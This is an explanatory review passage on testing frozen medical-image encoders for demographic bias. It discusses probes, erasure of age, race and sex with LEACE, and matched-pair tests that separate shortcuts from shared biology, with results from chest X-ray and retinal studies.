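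An audit that keeps the encoder frozen is the wrong test for a product whose developers fine-tune the encoder. Some encoders need to be tested both ways. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* explains that the developers of PanDerm, an encoder for skin images, used linear heads for most tasks but fine-tuned the encoder for harder ones, including a skin cancer detection benchmark and three studies with human readers. Performance gaps between groups measured with the linear heads would not describe the fine-tuned versions.

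For developers who fine-tune, an audit of the frozen encoder is at most a warning about bias their model might inherit. Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that the warning matters more when developers fine-tune on a few hundred labelled images than on tens of thousands, and when the label is both hard to see and strongly linked to the group.

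## Studies that detect and erase group membership in frozen representations

An audit of a frozen encoder often starts with an attribute probe, a classifier trained to predict group membership from the representation. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, a linear probe for sex on the chest X-ray encoder RAD-DINO was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.998.

This result shows that the representation contains information about sex, but not whether a head trained to detect disease uses that information or whether the head's errors differ between men and women. Suppose a disease head's score is the sum of two features, z₁ + z₂, and the average representations of two groups are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe can identify the group from z₁ − z₂, but the head's average score is 0 for both groups.

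Errors can also differ between groups when no probe could detect group membership, as in the earlier example of a code that was equally common in two groups but predicted the label well in only one. To test whether a head uses group information, researchers usually remove that information, retrain the head and measure what changes.

### Probes on encoders with no medical training

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined what can be concluded when a probe succeeds. They used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and four versions of one convolutional network. The table gives the AUROC of probes that distinguish each racial group from the other two.

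| Encoder's training | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet labels | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned race as a cue for disease, yet a probe on it predicted race as well as a probe on the disease network did. Even a network with random weights preserved enough of the image for a probe to beat the 0.5 expected from guessing.

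Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity. A failed probe would rule out use of the attribute, but a successful one doesn't establish it. (For the reasons given earlier, even a failure is not conclusive when the probe is a logistic regression.)

The disease network's errors also show why the probe is a poor guide to performance gaps between groups. With one threshold for everyone, the network gave the label "no finding" to 23% of Black patients' X-rays that lacked it, and to 20% of White patients'. After Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease prevalence, both figures were 20%. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the network found 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients, and resampling changed these only to 72% and 78%. Both outputs use the same representation,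 so being able to decode race from it cannot explain why only one gap disappeared.

A probe can also find information that doctors do not normally look for. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a probe on a self-supervised encoder with three experienced radiologists, using 480 chest X-rays balanced by sex, age and race. The probe identified more about the patients' demographics than the radiologists did. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task.

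Probing becomes less reliable when the groups are many and small. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, divided face photographs into 126 groups by ethnicity, age and gender. They trained linear probes on several layers of three networks trained with ImageNet labels. In the middle layers, the probes identified the groups very well on the training photographs but poorly on new ones.

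The probes' high training accuracy is weak evidence here because they had at most about 14,500 training photographs, while the ResNet-50 layer that Krug and Stober examined most closely has about 100,000 features. With more features than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels. In one of the networks, training accuracy was very high in every layer except the input and the last two. The last two have at most 2,048 features, which fits this explanation. Maps of each group's average activity better support Krug and Stober's main finding that all three networks distinguish age more clearly than ethnicity or gender.

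### Do stronger encodings produce larger gaps?

The best evidence that encoding group membership is associated with unfairness comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods and a range of settings. They then froze each network and trained a probe on it to detect group membership. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often the network missed disease.

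Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no finding, 0.71 for race in detecting pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

Networks that encoded less demographic information were also often the fairest at new hospitals. A network's fairness on MIMIC-CXR did not reliably predict its fairness there. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for effusion and age, but it was negative for five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute.

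These networks learned from disease labels, and the encoder and head changed together. A training method that makes a network depend less on age could weaken its encoding of age and shrink the gap without one causing the other. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests the link more directly by varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute and tracking the effect on fairness. That test also retrains the encoder, so it cannot show how a new head would use a fixed encoder.

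In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well six frozen encoders, including DINOv2, encoded 24 patient characteristics. They also trained linear heads to detect ten findings in MIMIC-CXR. To measure how much a head used a characteristic, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear regression could predict from that characteristic, retrained the head and recorded the drop in AUROC.

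| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The probe identified heart failure least well of the three, but the heads depended on it most. The odds ratio between a characteristic and a finding explained 51% of the variation in how much AUROC the heads lost. Adding how strongly the characteristic was encoded explained less than one percentage point more. The order of the 24 characteristics was almost the same for every encoder, with rank correlations of at least 0.969. A linear head's use of a characteristic therefore seems to depend much more on the labels than on the encoder.

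The race results need more caution. Kim and colleagues found an average difference of 0.07 in AUROC between the racial groups with the highest and lowest scores, and removing race left it almost unchanged (0.071 before, 0.070 after). They conclude that the gap doesn't come from a linear use of race. But their edit subtracts the same vector m_a from everyone in group a, so a head with fixed weights gives

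$$w^\top(z-m_a)+b=(w^\top z+b)-w^\top m_a$$

Removing race shifts the original head's scores for everyone in a group by the same amount, which leaves the order of patients within the group unchanged. AUROC within a group depends only on that order, so removing race could change the AUROC gap only if the head is retrained, however much the original head used race. With one threshold for everyone, the same shift could change how many cases the head misses in each group.

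Sampling error also inflates the gap between the best and worst of four groups. If all four had the same true AUROC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.034, the gap would still average about 0.07. Averaged across tasks, the groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues compared networks for a given task and attribute and measured errors at a threshold, while Kim and colleagues compared attributes within frozen encoders and measured gaps in AUROC. A weaker encoding of age can make one network fairer than another even if encoding strength does little to show whether age or sex is the bigger concern.

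### Erasing age, race and sex from chest X-ray representations

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari found that erasing demographic information changed thresholded errors. They trained heads on frozen DINOv2, RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP encoders, the last of which learned from biomedical images and their captions. For the erasure experiment, they used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from the BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO representations of CheXpert images, then trained new heads on the edited representations.

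Underdiagnosis is the rate at which a head calls a patient healthy when the X-ray shows a finding. The table gives the gap in this rate between each age group and patients aged 60 to 80, averaged over three runs. A positive gap means the head missed disease more often in the named group.

| Age group | BiomedCLIP, original | BiomedCLIP, erased | RAD-DINO, original | RAD-DINO, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
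| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| 80 and over | −0.027 | +0.035 | Not reported | Not reported |

Erasure removed about two-thirds of the gap for patients under 40 on BiomedCLIP and about a quarter on RAD-DINO. Both reductions were consistent over the three runs, although three runs are only enough for a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Erasure also lowered overall AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

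These figures come from heads with a hidden layer of 512 units, so the guarantee for linear heads does not cover them. After LEACE, a non-linear probe could still recover much of the information that linear probes no longer could. On RAD-DINO, the non-linear probe's AUROC for sex was 0.998 before erasure and 0.994 after. For age, it fell from 0.853 to 0.692 on RAD-DINO and from 0.820 to 0.561 on BiomedCLIP. The gap thus fell more on the encoder that kept less information about age, though two encoders are too few to establish a pattern.

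For patients aged 80 and over, the gap on BiomedCLIP changed sign. Before erasure, the head missed disease in these patients slightly less often than in the reference group, and afterwards slightly more often. The log-odds formula for heads that can read group membership may explain this. X-rays with no finding are more common among younger patients, so a head that can read age would tend to raise their "no finding" scores and lower those of the oldest. Erasing age would undo both adjustments. This fits the direction of all three changes on BiomedCLIP, where the gap fell by 0.113 for the youngest group and 0.051 for the next, and rose by 0.062 for the oldest.

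The paper reports only the differences between groups, so the gap for young patients may have shrunk because the heads missed less disease in those patients or because they missed more in the reference group. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044 on BiomedCLIP, but the interval for the remaining gap or its change was too wide to support a firm conclusion. This gap barely changed on RAD-DINO.

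The fairness pattern was different on a second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, where Askari and Golnari describe the gaps as small. Part of the difference comes from the choice of reference group, which was patients aged 40 to 60 on this dataset. The gap for those aged 60 to 80 was between −0.057 and −0.098. With the sign reversed, that is about the same as the gap between these two age groups on CheXpert. The large additional gap for patients under 40 on CheXpert seems to be absent. Askari and Golnari erased demographic information only on CheXpert, so there is no evidence that erasure would help on NIH ChestX-ray14.

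They also examined privacy and found that erasure did not make it harder to tell whether a patient's images had been in the head's training data.

### Separating a shortcut from biology

Erasing age can make a disease head less accurate for two reasons. The head may have used age as a shortcut because patients with the disease were older than those without it. Or the disease may change the image in some of the same ways as ageing, so that erasing age also erases some signs of the disease. For example, glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc.

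*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) separates these explanations by matching patients. It first removes two directions from the representation: the difference between the averages for men and women, and the difference between the averages for people aged 60 or over and younger people. It then retrains a linear head to measure how much the removal lowers AUROC.

Next, the method pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis in these pairs, so a shortcut has nothing to exploit, while shared biology should remain. Removing any two directions can cost some accuracy, so Sharma subtracts the cost of removing directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes. With Δ for the change in AUROC after erasure, the excess cost is

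$$E=\Delta_{\text{matched}}-\text{average of }\Delta_{\text{shuffled}}$$

A clearly negative E suggests shared biology. Sharma averaged it over 20 random pairings to reduce the influence of any one choice of patients.

The table summarises tests on six encoders, three for each task. PAPILA and ODIR-5K are collections of retinal photographs. The table gives the loss in AUROC after erasure, and "none" means that erasure lowered AUROC no more than removing the shuffled directions did.

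| Task | Matched pairs | Cost, all patients | Excess cost, age matched | Excess cost, age and sex matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 79 | 0.032 to 0.090 | None | Not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 316 | 0.008 to 0.022 | Up to 0.008 | Below 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart | 1,494 | Up to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Below 0.001 |
| Pleural effusion | 3,033 | 0.013 to 0.022 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

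Erasure reduced task performance in all 12 combinations of encoder and task, but the reductions almost disappeared after matching on both age and sex. Matching on age alone would have led to the wrong conclusion for some encoders. It left small reductions for glaucoma on ODIR-5K and for enlarged hearts, which appeared to reflect biology until Sharma also matched on sex.

The heads could still detect disease without help from demographics. On the matched PAPILA eyes, they reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, while age and sex alone predicted disease no better than chance. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, heads did not necessarily rely more on demographic information that was more strongly encoded. On PAPILA, DINOv2 encoded age less strongly than the retinal encoder RETFound, but its head's performance fell more after erasure (0.090 against 0.057).

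Among healthy eyes in PAPILA, the ten with RETFound's highest glaucoma scores belonged to people who were 15 years older on average than those whose eyes had the ten lowest scores. The two groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios, which doctors use to assess glaucoma. The head seems to have flagged healthy people partly because their eyes looked old.

Fine-tuning can make a glaucoma score depend more on age. When Sharma fine-tuned the last layers of RETFound on PAPILA, AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between the glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On the larger ODIR-5K dataset, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. The two datasets differ in both size and age balance, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

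Sharma checked the matching test on cases with known answers. Choosing younger healthy controls raised RETFound's performance loss from erasure on ODIR-5K from 0.030 to 0.058, but left the excess loss after age matching about the same. The test should behave this way when the only change is a stronger link between age and diagnosis.

Shared biology was harder to detect. Sharma simulated it by shifting the representations of glaucoma patients along the age direction. A shift of half a standard deviation raised the full performance drop from erasure to 0.125, but the excess in the matched test was only 0.007, because the head could recover much of the missing signal from related features. Halving the shift reduced the excess to 0.004. This is within the test's margin of error, since the test produced excesses of up to 0.005 in other simulations with no shared biology.

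The test therefore does not fully support Sharma's conclusion that shortcuts best explain all the losses in performance after erasure. It could have missed a moderate biological overlap, especially in the retinal images. The results do show that most of the measured loss depended on the demographic differences between people with and without the disease.

"Shortcut" also covers two different cases here. PAPILA's healthy controls are younger than its patients because of how its creators assembled the dataset, and a head that learns this will make mistakes elsewhere. But glaucoma really is more common in older people, and the matching test would give the same result for a head that learns an accurate age pattern from a representative population as for one that learns an artefact.

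### Why hiding the group need not be fair

Removing every trace of group differences can do harm if some of those differences are real. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) conclude that representations without group information are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

Their simplest example is breast cancer, which is much more common in women. An accurate head has to predict it more often for women, so the representation must contain some information about sex.

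The problem grows with the number of diagnoses. Suppose a disease affects 40% of one group and 20% of another. Knowing only whether a person has it is enough to guess their group with 60% balanced accuracy. With ten independent diseases of this kind, balanced accuracy rises to 76%. A representation that supports perfect diagnoses must therefore contain this much group information, even if the encoder learned nothing else about the groups.

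A less demanding goal is to make the two groups' representations match among people with the disease and, separately, among people without it. Every head then satisfies equalised odds, but risk scores can't be accurate for both groups when the disease is more common in one. If a representation is twice as common among people with the disease as among those without it, a person with that representation has a 57% chance of having the disease in a group with 40% prevalence and a 33% chance in a group with 20% prevalence. The head gives both people the same score, so the score must be wrong for at least one of them.

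Yang and colleagues observed this conflict in trained networks. When the task was to recognise X-rays with no finding, networks with smaller error gaps between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85). Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

Even matching within each label can hide medically important differences, because one label can cover many stages of a disease. For example, severity might be spread evenly from 1 to 5 in Group A and from 3 to 7 in Group B. An encoder that preserves the order of severity within each group but gives both groups the same distribution must represent a Group B patient with severity 3 like a Group A patient with severity 1. Two equally ill patients then receive different scores because of their group. The encoder, rather than the head, now causes the unequal treatment, which makes it harder to notice.

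An alternative is to require that each patient's prediction would stay the same if only their group changed. Petersen and colleagues consider this closer to what people usually mean by equal treatment, but difficult to define for medical images. Sex affects body shape, tissue, organ size and sometimes the appearance of disease, so someone would have to decide which of these to change when imagining the same patient with a different sex.

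They also suggest that encoding group information could sometimes help. A network can represent the physical differences that matter for a diagnosis on a continuous scale, while rules based on recorded race or gender have to use coarse social categories. A continuous representation might work better for people of mixed race, for example. They acknowledge that this is idealised, and whether real encoders learn such a representation is an open question.

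### When decodability is a warning

Both interpretations of a successful probe are partly right, and the choice between them depends largely on whether the link between group and disease will stay the same. Suppose a head is trained on patients among whom 40% of Group A and 20% of Group B have a disease. If it can detect group membership, it will assign members of Group A 2.7 times the odds of disease as members of Group B with the same medical signs. This adjustment makes its predictions more accurate in a similar population, but at a hospital where both groups have a prevalence of 30%, it gives equally ill patients different predicted risks. A head that couldn't detect group membership would avoid this error but miss a real difference in risk in the original population.

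Yang and colleagues' results at new hospitals are therefore the best reason to take strong encoding seriously. They are consistent with the idea that networks learn demographic patterns that hold in one place but not another. Underdiagnosis of younger patients also fell after erasure, which suggests that group information affected decisions in at least one dataset.

A successful probe on its own is weak evidence that an encoder is unfair, because probes succeed on almost every encoder that researchers have examined, including one trained only on everyday photographs. Comparing probe scores is more informative when the encoders, task and attribute are like those in Yang and colleagues' experiments and the head will serve a population with different disease patterns.

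After erasure with LEACE, linear probes on RETFound's ODIR-5K representations could no longer identify people aged 60 or over, but a small non-linear probe still had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.722 before erasure. The linear probes' failure would therefore give false reassurance to someone who plans to train a non-linear head.

Whether to erase group information also depends on who controls the head. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examines an encoder that its provider offers only through a programming interface. If the provider leaves group information in, users who know some patients' groups can erase it themselves or adjust for differences in risk, a choice they lose if the provider removes it. But if users never check for group information, their heads can rely on it without the users noticing.
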